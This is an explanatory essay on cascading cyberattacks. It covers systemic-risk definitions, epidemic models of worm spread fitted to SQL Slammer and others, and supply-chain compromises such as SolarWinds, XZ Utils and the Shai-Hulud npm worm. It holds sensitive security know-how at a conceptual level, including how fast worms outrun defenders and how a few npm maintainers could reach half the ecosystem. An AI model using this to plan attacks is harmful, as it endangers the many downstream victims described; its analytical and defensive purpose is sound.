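# Cyberattacks as a cascading global risk: how an individual or small group could cause large-scale harm

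## What a cascading cyberattack is

In July 2024 a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed computers around the world, and Fortune (2024) reported disruption at airlines, banks and hospitals. This was an accident, but an attacker could exploit the same dependence on a single supplier.

A cascade is a chain in which one failure causes further failures in systems that depend on the first. A cascading cyberattack sets off such a chain, whether or not the attacker intended it. Most cyberattacks do not cascade, and they harm only a narrow set of victims. The few that do can disrupt services and cause financial losses for people who have never heard of the organisation where the first failure occurred.

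Analysts have long seen states as the main actors able to cause a shock of that size. Forscey, Bateman and colleagues (2022), in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, a primer from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, say that more criminals and extremist groups may become able to cause one as shared weaknesses accumulate. Athey, Gandal and Moore, in a later paper with the same main title, think catastrophic failures are likely and say that recent advances in AI make attackers better at getting through defences.

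### Basic terms

Many attacks begin with a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not allow. For example, in November 2021 Chinese researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free logging utility used in millions and perhaps billions of devices. The flaw could let an intruder take total control of a machine.

A *patch* is a software update that repairs a vulnerability. Forscey and colleagues recount that the volunteers responsible for Log4j took two weeks to release one, then had to issue a second and a third as further gaps emerged. Organisations struggled to apply any of them because Log4j often lies under many layers of other software.

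A *zero-day* is a vulnerability with no fix available when someone first uses or discloses it. The Log4j flaw was a zero-day by this definition because attacks began before the first patch came out. Some glossaries define the term more narrowly, including that of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2016), which uses it only for flaws that vendors do not yet know about.

A *worm* is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine, as SQL Slammer did in 2003 when it infected tens of thousands of computers. A *botnet* is a network of hijacked machines that one operator controls. In 2016 criminals used a botnet called Mirai to flood the company Dyn with traffic. Dyn helped run the Domain Name System, which turns a web address into the numerical address of a machine. While Dyn was overwhelmed, people could not reach Twitter or PayPal.

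*Ransomware* locks data or systems so that its operators can demand payment. In 2021 a criminal group used a zero-day in an IT management tool made by Kaseya to infect between 800 and 1,500 businesses with ransomware in one attack.

*Operational technology* is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, such as the ventilation in an office tower. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists industrial control systems, building management systems and fire control systems as examples.

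### How many systems come to fail together

*Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* (Welburn and Strong, 2021), a paper from the US research institute RAND, traces systemic cyber risk to cascading, common-cause and independent failures.

A cascading failure spreads from firm to firm through the supply chains and computer networks that connect them. *Systemic cyber risks* (Welburn 2020) uses the attack on Dyn, a domain name service provider, as its standard example. PayPal relied on Dyn, so there did not have to be anything wrong with PayPal's own machines for its customers to lose access to them.

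In a common-cause failure, many systems fail together because they share a flaw or component, without one bringing down the next. Welburn's example is WannaCry, ransomware that exploited a Windows flaw and infected more than 230,000 computer systems within a day in 2017.

Independent failures have separate causes, and one does not lead to another. *Risk mitigation services in cyber insurance* gives examples like a firm losing a laptop or a careless employee giving away data. The paper adds that a company cannot tell from its own losses whether a failure was independent or part of a common one, and has little reason to care. Its insurer cares a great deal, because a common failure brings claims from many customers at once.

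A cascade differs from a common cause in what would have protected the second victim. WannaCry was a common cause, and a patched copy of Windows would have protected each victim. The attack on Dyn caused a cascade. PayPal could not have stayed reachable by patching its own systems, only by having another way to direct customers to its machines. This difference in remedies is one reason to keep the two apart. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of civilisational risk, requires the same distinction for judging compound harm, along with a check on which safeguards would still work.

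A cascade can also happen within a single company. On 4 October 2021, someone at Facebook entered a wrong command during routine maintenance. A bug in the auditing system let the command run, and it disconnected every data centre. In response, Facebook's Domain Name System servers stopped announcing where to find the company on the internet. The network failure then locked out the staff who had to fix it, and billions of users had no service for six hours. The lockout resembles what *Modelling interdependencies between the electricity and information infrastructures* (2008) calls an escalating failure, in which one breakdown makes a separate one worse or slower to repair.

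The same 2008 paper notes that a common cause can start a cascade. For example, CrowdStrike's update made identical software fail on many machines at once, which then stopped the flights and hospital procedures that relied on those machines. Forscey and colleagues call this a hybrid. Their other terms differ from RAND's, and *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) uses a third set.

| What happens | Welburn and Strong | Forscey and colleagues | *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* |
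|---|---|---|---|
| Separate failures with separate causes | Independent | No term | Idiosyncratic |
| Many systems fail through something they share | Common cause | Contagion (horizontal failure) | Systematic |
| One failure brings on the next | Cascading | Chain reaction (vertical failure) | Systemic |
| A shared flaw sets off several chains | No term | Hybrid | No term |

The columns do not match exactly. The insurance paper classifies WannaCry as a systemic risk because the malware spread through connected devices and firms, whereas Welburn classifies it as common cause. Both classifications have some merit. The malware did spread between computers, but it infected each one through a flaw in that computer's own copy of Windows, so WannaCry was a common-cause failure by the test of what would have saved the second victim.

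### What counts as systemic

Forscey and colleagues define systemic cyber risk as the chance that one failure in cyberspace spreads in "widening ripples" until the results are catastrophic. In other words, one cyber event could harm a whole sector, a country or the world economy, as well as its direct victims. They acknowledge that no definition is generally accepted and that most are vague.

One difference between definitions is the mechanism they require. The World Economic Forum's *Understanding Systemic Cyber Risk* (2016) proposed a working definition in which an event starts at an individual component of critical infrastructure, cascades into related components, and seriously harms public health or safety, the economy or national security. The Forum knew of no event that had met this definition by then. Scheuermann's *Cyber Risks, Systemic Risks, and Cyber Insurance* also requires a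 cascade, through a network of similar and interconnected parts. It sorts 19 types of cyber risk and concludes that only some are systemic. A definition by Helbing, reproduced in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), contrasts cascading failures with statistically independent ones. This contrast leaves out common-cause failures, which are neither cascading nor independent.

The World Economic Forum's *Systemic Cybersecurity Risk and role of the Global Community* (2022) widens the Forum's earlier account. It treats a defect in widely used hardware or software as a source of systemic risk in its own right, along with shared services such as cloud providers, dependence on another organisation's operations, and the loss of trust in data. This wider account is more useful for judging what an attacker could do because it covers both WannaCry and Dyn.

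Institutions also disagree about which system is at stake. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) focuses on the United States and uses a list of 55 national critical functions, such as water supply and elections. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) focuses on the stability of the EU's financial system. On the evidence it had, ESRB (2020) thought that operational trouble spreading between institutions would probably not destabilise that system unless confidence also failed or losses spread through financial links. Many people in insurance call a cyber risk systemic when they cannot insure it.

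Whether the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline counts as systemic depends on which of these definitions is used. The company shut down pipelines that supply fuel to the US East Coast, and Forscey and colleagues think CISA might well call that systemic. But the disruption was short, financial markets stayed stable, and insurers paid little because most of the losses fell on people further down the supply chain who probably had no cover.

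Experts disagree on whether a systemic cyber event has ever happened. Reports from the Swiss Re Institute in 2017 and the EastWest Institute in 2019 found no examples. The analytics firm Cyberhedge called the SolarWinds breach a systemic event. In that breach, which came to light in 2020, intruders compromised a widely used IT management product.

### Reach and consequence

An event's *reach* is the number of systems it affects, and its *consequence* is what stops when each of those systems fails.

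CrowdStrike's update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024), but a great many people relied on the work those machines did. Microsoft said the economic and societal effects were broad despite the small percentage, according to Gulf News, which also reported that emergency phone lines went down and hospitals delayed procedures.

The SolarWinds intruders could potentially have entered tens of thousands of organisations, but their main purpose seems to have been espionage. FDD (2021), a Washington think tank, found none of the large-scale business disruption caused by NotPetya, destructive malware that Russia aimed at Ukraine in 2017. NotPetya also affected tens of thousands of companies and cost some of them hundreds of millions of dollars each.

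A large data theft can reach many victims without causing much of a cascade, because copying a file leaves the original in place. A shop can still sell and a clinic can still open its records, so nothing that depends on them stops. Welburn says that cyberattacks, rather than data breaches, generally carry the risk of a cascade. The Forum's 2016 paper excludes even very costly breaches, such as the one at the retailer Target, from systemic risk. The harm to victims may still be severe. FDD thought the SolarWinds breach could cost government alone hundreds of millions of dollars.

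Altered data is more dangerous in this respect than stolen data. People may not notice the change or know when it was made, and the World Economic Forum points out that this makes it hard to restore a good copy. Organisations that rely on the data may then have to stop work until they can trust it again.

Multiplying reach by an average consequence will not give the total loss when the failures affect one another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* writes systemic risk as an expected loss:

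$$R_{\text{systemic}} = \mathbb{E}[g(X_1, X_2, \dots, X_n; \mathcal{D})]$$

Here the *X*s are the separate disturbances, *D* is the set of dependencies between systems, and *g* is the rule that turns them into a total loss. If no system depended on another, *g* could be a plain sum. Dependencies may make the total loss differ from that sum, and assessing organisations one at a time can miss the difference. Expected loss is also a different quantity from the probability of one particular catastrophe, so it is a poor guide to that probability.

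### Why a small effort can cause large losses

One piece of malware can be used against many victims because software costs almost nothing to copy, and every copy works equally well against anyone running the same vulnerable program. Victims very often run the same programs, since organisations in different industries choose the same hardware, software and service providers because they are good or cheap. One flaw can then expose thousands or even millions of users at once, as the American Academy of Actuaries observes.

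Forscey and colleagues argue that when adding another victim costs almost nothing, attackers have an incentive to design operations that hit as many victims as possible, which raises the chance of a systemic event even if nobody intends one. Conditions outside computing add to the losses. Just-in-time shipping leaves little slack when a port shuts down, and heavily indebted firms may not survive a bad month.

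A cascading attack also harms people the attacker never dealt with. Supermarkets in Sweden had to close in July 2021 after the attack on Kaseya, a company based in Florida. Customers lost time and stock spoiled, but the criminals bore none of these losses and had not planned to profit from them.

Copying the code costs little, but somebody still has to find the flaw, write code that works and get it to a first victim, all of which may take skill, time and money. Past attacks give mixed evidence of how much is needed. A state was behind NotPetya, which did an estimated $10 billion of damage, while criminals carried out the attacks on Dyn and Kaseya.

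### Starting an event and controlling it

An attacker can start a large event by compromising a single system that many others depend on. Controlling what happens next is much harder, because the attacker would need to know who depends on whom, how each of them will react and where the chain will end. Nobody has all this information, since components are hidden inside other components and companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep their arrangements private. The same lack of information hampers defenders.

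NotPetya first infected computers through Ukrainian accounting software, then crippled international shipping. In February 2022, an attack on satellite services in Ukraine disrupted wind farms across Central Europe. The World Economic Forum says nobody predicted, or could have predicted, how the disruption would reach the wind farms or, in another case, Swedish supermarkets. The problem dates back to 1988, when a bug made the Morris worm spread so fast that important institutions disconnected from the internet.

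Because attackers can't control how a cascade spreads, a small gang that wants only ransom may do far more damage than it planned, and someone who wants a particular catastrophe cannot count on causing it, since the chain of failures may stop early. Forscey and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because a patient opponent can search for hidden points of concentration and turn an unlikely sequence of failures into a near certainty. They also observe that no cyber event up to 2022 came close to the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic, and that most adversaries had not yet shown any intention of causing systemic harm. It is hard to tell from the events alone how much of that record is due to restraint and how much to the difficulty of causing such harm.

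## Malware that spreads by itself

A worm's author has to infect only the first machine, because each infected machine then looks for others to infect. Where the worm ends up is hard to foresee, but its early growth is fairly predictable and resembles the spread of a disease through a crowd. Researchers have used the mathematics of epidemics to describe malicious software since at least 1991.

### The epidemic equation

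The simplest model divides vulnerable machines into those that carry the worm and those that do not yet. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, applied it to worms. In terms of the number of infected machines, the model is:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta I\left(1 - \frac{I}{N}\right)$$

*N* is the number of machines with the flaw that the worm exploits. *I* is the number infected at time *t*, so *dI/dt* is the number of new infections per second. The contact rate, β, is the average number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per second. The term in brackets is the share of vulnerable machines still uninfected. It excludes contacts with machines that already carry the worm, which cause no new infections.

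At the start, *I* is tiny compared with *N*, so the bracket is close to 1 and the equation reduces to *dI/dt* = β*I*. Twice as many infected machines then produce twice as many new infections per second. This is exponential growth, with a doubling time of ln 2/β, or about 0.69/β. Once half the machines are infected, half of all contacts reach machines that already have the malware. The rate of new infections peaks at that point, then falls as the remaining targets become harder to find. The number of infected machines therefore follows an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve.

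For a worm that tries addresses at random, β is the number of attempts per second multiplied by the chance that an attempt lands on a vulnerable machine. That chance is proportional to *N*. A flaw present in twice as many machines gives a worm twice as many victims and lets it spread twice as fast, which is one reason widely shared software matters so much.

### Slammer, doubling by doubling

SQL Slammer, also called Sapphire, appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft database software, although a patch had been available for about six months. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, reconstructed the outbreak from traffic that reached networks they could monitor. Their best record came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin, where any traffic was suspicious. They counted 74,856 infected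 addresses in the first half hour, which they considered a lower bound. They also found that the number of infections initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one second.

A doubling time of 8.5 seconds implies a β of about 0.082 per second, so each infected machine infected another roughly every 12 seconds. Going from one machine to 75,000 takes log₂ 75,000, or about 16.2, doublings, which is 138 seconds at 8.5 seconds each. The table compares unchecked doubling with the full equation, assuming the outbreak started from a single machine.

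| Time since first infection | Unchecked doubling | Epidemic equation, *N* = 75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 | 12 |
| 1 minute | 133 | 133 |
| 2 minutes | 17,800 | 14,400 |
| 3 minutes | 2.4 million | 72,700 |

The two columns are the same for the first minute. By the third minute, unchecked doubling would give far more infections than there were vulnerable machines.

The real worm slowed down sooner than the equation predicts, taking up to 10 minutes to reach 90% of its targets instead of less than three. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) shows that the model fits the data very well until the traffic abruptly levels off. By then the infected machines were sending so much traffic that they had filled their own connections, and some networks had failed under the load. Slammer contained no destructive instructions, so this congestion caused most of the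 damage. Airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working, and emergency call staff in Bellevue, Washington lost the use of their data-entry terminals.

To hold Slammer to 1% of its targets, defenders would have had to stop it at 750 machines, which it reached in about 80 seconds. In that time they would have had to notice a few hundred infected computers, work out what they were sending, and get network operators on several continents to block it. Many sites began blocking the traffic within an hour, which was quick by normal standards. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected.

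Simulations in *Internet Quarantine* point to the same limit. One simulated worm had nearly the same β as Slammer, and a defence that could recognise and block its traffic had to act within about two minutes, even if every network on the internet took part.

Slower worms leave more time to respond, but people do not always use it. Code Red infected almost 360,000 machines in about 14 hours in July 2001, with the number of infections doubling about every 37 minutes. It took 16 days for most of those machines to be free of the flaw the worm exploited.

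### How much protection stops a worm

Defenders who cannot react in time can still prepare. *Resilience of Networks to Spreading Computer Viruses* (2024) borrows another quantity from epidemiology, the reproduction number *R*, which is the number of machines that one infected machine would go on to infect if all the others were vulnerable. Suppose that defenders protect a share *p* of the machines, chosen at random. That share of the would-be infections fails, and each infected machine now infects only *R*(1 − *p*) others. The outbreak shrinks if this number is below 1:

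$$R(1-p) < 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

Protecting just over half the machines is enough if *R* is 2, but if *R* is 10, it takes just over 90%. The unprotected machines benefit too, because the chain of infections tends to run out before reaching them. Some machines are still infected when *R*(1 − *p*) is below 1. At 0.8, for example, an outbreak that starts from one machine infects five on average, including the first.

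Protection is imperfect, so *Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission* divides the threshold by the vaccine's effectiveness. The same correction works for computers. If a defence works on 95% of the machines that have it, an *R* of 10 requires coverage of about 95% rather than 90%. Once *R* exceeds 20, even full coverage is not enough.

The epidemic equation has no finite *R*, because in it an infected machine goes on spreading the worm forever. To get one, suppose that somebody cleans or disconnects each infected machine after an average time *D*, so that *R* = β*D*. Slammer's early growth rate then gives these thresholds:

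| Average time before an infected machine is cleaned | *R* | Share that must be protected in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.8 | None |
| 1 minute | 4.9 | 80% |
| 10 minutes | 49 | 98% |
| 1 hour | 294 | 99.7% |

These figures are rough because they ignore the congestion that slowed the real worm, but they show why a threshold that sounds attainable for a slow virus is nearly out of reach for a fast worm. Moore and colleagues make the same objection to earlier work on computer viruses, noting that worms spread many orders of magnitude faster while repairs happen at about the same pace as before.

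Protection below the threshold still slows a worm and limits how many machines it can infect. If the owners of half the machines that Slammer infected had installed the patch, its doubling time would have been 17 seconds instead of 8.5, and it could have infected at most half as many machines. But a doubling time of 17 seconds is still too short for anyone to respond by hand.

### Where real networks break the model

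The equation assumes that any infected machine is equally likely to reach any vulnerable one. This is a reasonable assumption for Slammer, which picked addresses at random, but it poorly describes malware that spreads by email through the contacts in address books, because a few people or mailing lists have far more contacts than everyone else.

In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated an outbreak in an evenly connected network and found that protecting about 38% of the machines at random ended it, close to the 36% that theory predicted. In a network with such hubs, the share that had to be protected at random approached 100% as the network grew, because random protection misses too many hubs, and any hub it misses can reinfect a large part of the network. Protecting the best-connected machines first lowered that share to about 16%. In their model, a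 cleaned machine can catch the infection again, like a computer that someone disinfects but never patches.

β is not constant either. Congestion lowered it for Slammer, and for a worm that relies on people opening a message it depends on whether they are awake and at work. The equation also leaves out patching and cleaning during the outbreak, which is reasonable over ten minutes but not over a week.

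The equation describes an average outbreak, but chance has a large effect while only a few machines are infected. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red 100 times. After four hours, it had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but more than 80% in the worst 5% of runs. They judged defences by that bad case because a defence designed for the average would regularly fail.

Many vulnerable machines are out of a worm's reach behind a firewall, which filters incoming traffic. If the worm gets past the firewall, for example on an infected laptop, it may be able to infect a whole office of unpatched machines. The spread then looks more like many small outbreaks starting at different times than one smooth curve.

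### Four outbreaks

The Morris worm was the first to spread by itself across the internet on a large scale. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released it on 2 November 1988 from a computer at MIT to disguise its origin. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, he wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was and intended the worm to go unnoticed. It was supposed to avoid machines that already had a copy, but Morris feared that administrators would fake the sign of an existing copy to keep it out, so he had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He had badly underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine, and copies piled up until computers slowed to a halt. The epidemic equation does not capture this kind of harm because it tracks the number of infected machines, not the number of copies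 on each.

GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report from the US Congress's audit office, estimated that the worm infected up to 6,000 of the just over 60,000 computers on the internet. Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, gives 3,000 to 6,000. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. Programmers at Berkeley published a first set of countermeasures in less than 12 hours, but some sites were slow to hear of them because they had disconnected for safety. Most sites had removed the worm after two days, and it apparently did no permanent damage. The court sentenced Morris to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

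ILOVEYOU, which spread in May 2000, relied on people opening an email attachment that looked like a love letter, usually from someone they knew. Opening it overwrote files and sent copies to everyone in the recipient's address book. It reportedly infected 45 million machines within a day. Spafford considers it closer to a Trojan horse, a harmful program disguised as something harmless, than to a true worm. Onel de Guzman, a computer science student in Manila at the time, admitted 20 years later in the BBC's *Love Bug's creator tracked down to repair shop in Manila* that he had written it. He said he had wanted passwords to get online without paying and had not expected it to reach Europe or the United States. The Philippines had no law against what he had done, and nobody was prosecuted.

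Official warnings came too late for most victims. Brock (2000), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, told the US Senate that the federal warning centre heard of the virus at 5:45 in the morning, Washington time, and posted its first public alert at 11. Of the 20 government agencies his GAO team contacted, 12 first learned of the virus from their own users. Some agencies blocked every message that named the virus, including advice on how to deal with it.

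Seven of the 20 avoided widespread infection, largely because they used a different email program. Updated antivirus software and mail filters gradually brought the outbreak under control, although at least 14 versions appeared and some got past the early filters. Estimates of the worldwide damage ranged from $100 million to over $10 billion. Brock said that GAO had no basis for judging them, and the range is too wide to give much idea of the true cost.

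The Mirai malware spread in 2016 among internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers, many of which still had their factory passwords. Owners rarely noticed because the infected devices kept working. Three American men in their early twenties later pleaded guilty to creating Mirai. One of them had published the code in autumn 2016, and other people soon used it to build their own botnets.

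On 21 October 2016, attackers used one of these later botnets against Dyn, which restored service the same day. A person who was a minor at the time later pleaded guilty to taking part. Mirai itself infected hundreds of thousands of devices. The epidemic model describes how the attackers gathered these devices, but not the cascade that followed. Variants of Mirai circulated for years because many of the devices had no automatic updates, and restarting a device removed the malware only until it was infected again.

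The WannaCry ransomware attack began on 12 May 2017. It spread between Windows computers without anyone opening anything and demanded about $300 for each machine. It infected more than 230,000 systems. Hospitals in England cancelled thousands of appointments, and companies in many countries stopped work. The code it used to break in had leaked from a collection widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

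The outbreak grew so large because many organisations had not installed the patch Microsoft had released for the flaw two months earlier, in March. The kill switch was an accident of the worm's design. Before doing anything else, each copy contacted an unregistered web address and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address within hours to track the worm, and found that he had largely stopped it. The switch worked on every copy worldwide that could reach the address, which patching could not have matched that afternoon, but it did not unlock files that were already locked.

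### Why internet-wide worms became rarer

After Slammer, Moore and colleagues expected fast worms to become a standard tool for attackers. Several large worms followed over the next few years, but after that internet-wide outbreaks became uncommon.

Better defence is part of the reason. In 2004 Microsoft began turning on the Windows firewall by default, and automatic updates became normal for home computers. Home routers also helped, although largely by accident, because they put several machines behind one public address and ignore most incoming connections that none of those machines requested. For a worm that tries addresses at random, hiding half of the vulnerable machines halves both the number of possible victims and the speed of spread. Email programs also changed, and the security company Sophos thinks an outbreak like ILOVEYOU probably would not get far today, although it has a commercial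 interest in that view because it sells products meant to stop such outbreaks.

Criminals also found better ways to make money. A worm that spreads widely attracts the attention of security companies and police, and most of the machines it infects are worth little. WannaCry's operators collected roughly $140,000 in ransom, well under a dollar for each infected system. A gang that breaks into one large company can demand millions. A worm still makes commercial sense for attackers who want many low-value machines, as Mirai's creators did.

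It is hard to separate the two explanations, because better defences also make worms less profitable. A partial test came in 2019, when Microsoft warned that a flaw called BlueKeep could enable another worm like WannaCry. Close to a million machines were exposed on the internet, but no such worm appeared. Some criminals used the flaw to install software that mined cryptocurrency, but they did not make it spread by itself. They seem to have lacked an incentive to do so, but the attack often crashed the target machine, so technical difficulty may also have held them back.

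Both explanations are probably right. Defence best explains the decline of worms on ordinary personal computers, since later worms spread mainly on devices that nobody updates and in organisations that patch slowly. Incentives help to explain why attackers leave many of the remaining gaps alone, but they are a less secure protection than a patch, because an attacker who wants disruption more than money has different incentives. Six weeks after WannaCry, NotPetya used the same Windows flaw, for which a patch had been available for more than three months. Worms have also spread by new routes, including the packages of code that programmers share, where a firewall offers little protection.

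## Software suppliers and open-source components that many organisations share

A supply-chain attack reaches many victims through a supplier, component or update they trust. Once the attacker has broken into a supplier, its normal distribution carries the malicious code to its customers. A firewall gives little protection against a malicious package because the victim's own computer requests the download.

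### How a program comes to depend on code its owner never chose

Programmers save time by reusing code that other people have published. A developer building a website for a shop might download a package that displays dates in several languages. This package is a *direct dependency* of the website. Its author probably used other people's packages, and those authors did the same. These further packages are *indirect dependencies*, and they arrive automatically with the first one. The developer may never see their names, and the shop's owner did not choose any of the packages.

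Much of this code is open source, so anyone may read, change and use it for free. The largest collection is npm, for JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Each package has one or more *maintainers*, who can publish new versions, and many of them are volunteers. The blog Open Source Security (2025) looked at the roughly 13,000 npm packages with over a million downloads a month and found that about half had a single maintainer. This changed only among the most downloaded packages. Of ten packages with over a billion downloads, nine had more than one maintainer.

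Updates usually arrive without anyone reviewing them. A developer normally specifies a range of acceptable versions, and npm installs the newest version in that range. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) points out that this delivers security fixes to every project quickly, but malicious versions just as quickly.

Developers can *pin* a dependency, which means accepting only one exact version. A simulation by He and colleagues followed 20,000 projects over 12 months, with and without pinning every direct dependency. Pinning reduced the median number of links through which a malicious update could enter only slightly, from 65 to 60. Developers cannot pin the packages that their dependencies rely on, and conflicting pins can make npm install several versions of the same package, each with its own dependencies. In projects with about 500 dependencies or more, pinning could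 increase the exposure.

Suppliers of commercial software add a digital signature to their updates. A valid signature shows that the file was signed with the supplier's key and has not been altered since. If an intruder changes the code before the supplier signs it, customers' computers will accept the altered update as genuine.

### How many strangers an installation trusts

Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, traced the direct and indirect dependencies of every package on npm as of April 2018, when it had 676,539 packages and 199,327 maintainers. Installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. The average number of direct dependencies had risen only from 1.3 in 2011 to 2.8 in 2018, but indirect dependencies had grown much faster because each new dependency brings its own.

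A small risk per maintainer adds up over that many people. If each of *n* maintainers has a chance *q* of losing control of their account in a given year, and the accounts are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If each of 39 maintainers' accounts has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being compromised (an invented figure), the chance that at least one is compromised is 3.8%. This calculation assumes that the compromises are independent, which is no longer true once a worm can use one maintainer's account to get into the next.

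Zimmermann and colleagues also examined each package's *reach*, the set of packages that rely on it directly or indirectly. The average size of this set equals the average number of packages relied on, since both count the same links from opposite ends, but reach can be far more concentrated. If five packages each rely only on a sixth, whoever controls the sixth can affect all five, even though each of the five trusts just one other package.

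A small number of packages and maintainers could affect a large share of npm. The five packages with the greatest reach each had between 134,774 and 166,086 others relying on them, or 20 to 25% of the collection. There were 391 maintainers whose packages could each affect more than 10,000 others, and 20 maintainers together could reach more than half of npm. The study chose those 20 by repeatedly adding the maintainer who increased the total most. Fewer might be enough, because this method does not guarantee the smallest possible group. Concentration also helps defenders, since the study estimated that vetting about 140 maintainers would halve the risk from compromised accounts.

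By July 2025 npm held over 3.5 million packages, according to *Detecting and Characterizing Low and No Functionality Packages in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025), about five times as many as Zimmermann and colleagues had studied. Newer counts of dependencies cover only samples of the collection. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) compared 50 popular projects from each of ten collections, including Maven for Java and PyPI for Python.

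| Study | What it counted | Indirect dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | All npm packages, 2018 | About 80 on average |
| He and colleagues | 10,000 popular npm packages, 2022–23 | Median 11, average 66 |
| He and colleagues | 10,000 other projects that use npm, 2022–23 | Median 150, average 392 |
| Arafat | 50 npm projects, including development tools | 53 on average |
| Arafat | 50 Maven projects | 75 on average |
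| Arafat | 50 PyPI projects | 6 on average |

The samples differ too much to show a trend, but they correct the picture from 2019. A few packages with very many dependencies pull the average up, so a typical npm package relies on far fewer than 80 others. But most people use finished programs rather than single packages, and a typical finished program relies on more. Arafat's figures also suggest that the problem extends beyond npm, since Java projects bring in about as much outside code as JavaScript projects.

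Accidental flaws spread through the same links. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) checked 1.08 million npm packages, drawn from a list dated September 2023, against databases of known vulnerabilities. Of these packages, 61% had at least one dependency and 21.6% relied on at least one package version with a known flaw. Half of the cases in which a package inherited a flaw came from 23 of about 1,500 flaws. Removing the 20 most common flaws would eliminate 47% of these cases but leave only 16% of the affected packages free of known flaws, because most had inherited several.

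These figures probably overstate the danger because, as Robinson and colleagues acknowledge, a program can contain a vulnerable component without ever running the vulnerable part. They also found that 83% of the flaws had a fix available before anyone published a warning. They conclude that exposure lasts so long mainly because projects are slow to install fixes.

### Four cases compared by mechanism

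The attack on SolarWinds exploited customers' trust in software updates. Intruders whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the company's systems and added malicious code to Orion, its network management product. From March 2020, SolarWinds unknowingly signed the altered software and sent it to customers as a routine update. The security company FireEye discovered the malicious code in December, while investigating a break-in at its own network. NotPetya had entered Ukrainian companies in a similar way, through an update to accounting software.

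Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in Log4j, was introduced by accident, and the main difficulty for defenders was finding every copy. Google engineers first counted over 35,000 affected Java packages, about 8% of those in the Maven repository. In more than 80% of them, Log4j was at least two steps down the chain of dependencies, so the package's own dependency list did not mention it. A few days later, the engineers published a narrower count of about 17,000 packages that used the part of Log4j containing the flaw.

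MOVEit is a commercial product that organisations use to send large files to one another. In May 2023 a criminal group called Clop used a zero-day to copy data from MOVEit servers around the world. MOVEit's maker, Progress Software, released a patch within days, but Clop had already taken a great deal of data. Many victims had never bought MOVEit. For example, Clop obtained the details of staff at British Airways, Boots and the BBC because those employers used the British payroll company Zellis, which used MOVEit.

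XZ Utils is a free compression tool included in most versions of Linux. A volunteer named Lasse Collin had long maintained it almost alone when, in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful work. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same operation, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan gained the right to publish releases, and in February 2024 published one containing a back door.

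The back door targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to computers remotely. Some Linux distributors had connected OpenSSH to another component that used XZ Utils, a dependency OpenSSH's own developers had not chosen. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer testing database software, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March, before the back door had reached most of the stable versions of Linux that organisations normally run. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

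No single rule about updates would have protected an organisation in all four cases. Installing updates quickly was the right response to Log4Shell, but SolarWinds customers received the malicious code by installing an update. In the XZ case, people running the newest test versions of Linux were at risk, while users of older and slower-moving releases were safe. The MOVEit patch came after the first thefts.

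Log4Shell was a common-cause failure, since each victim had its own copy of the flawed software and could have fixed it. The MOVEit thefts also began as a common-cause failure, but for the BBC they were closer to a cascade, because the BBC could not patch its payroll company's server.

### Worms in shared packages, 2025 and 2026

The XZ operation took more than two years of manual work. In September 2025, attackers automated a cruder approach with a worm called Shai-Hulud. It stole passwords and access keys from developers who installed an infected npm package, then used those credentials to publish infected versions of other packages the developers maintained.

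The security company Socket disclosed the worm on 15 September. By the end of the month it had affected more than 500 packages, according to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) and the CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025). Some of those packages belonged to CrowdStrike.

This kind of worm spreads through existing links between people and the packages they control, much as email malware spreads through address books. A maintainer with many packages acts as a hub.

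Fortinet dates the first reports of a second wave to 24 November 2025. According to BeyondMachines, this wave hit packages from the software companies Zapier, PostHog and Postman, along with hundreds of supporting libraries.

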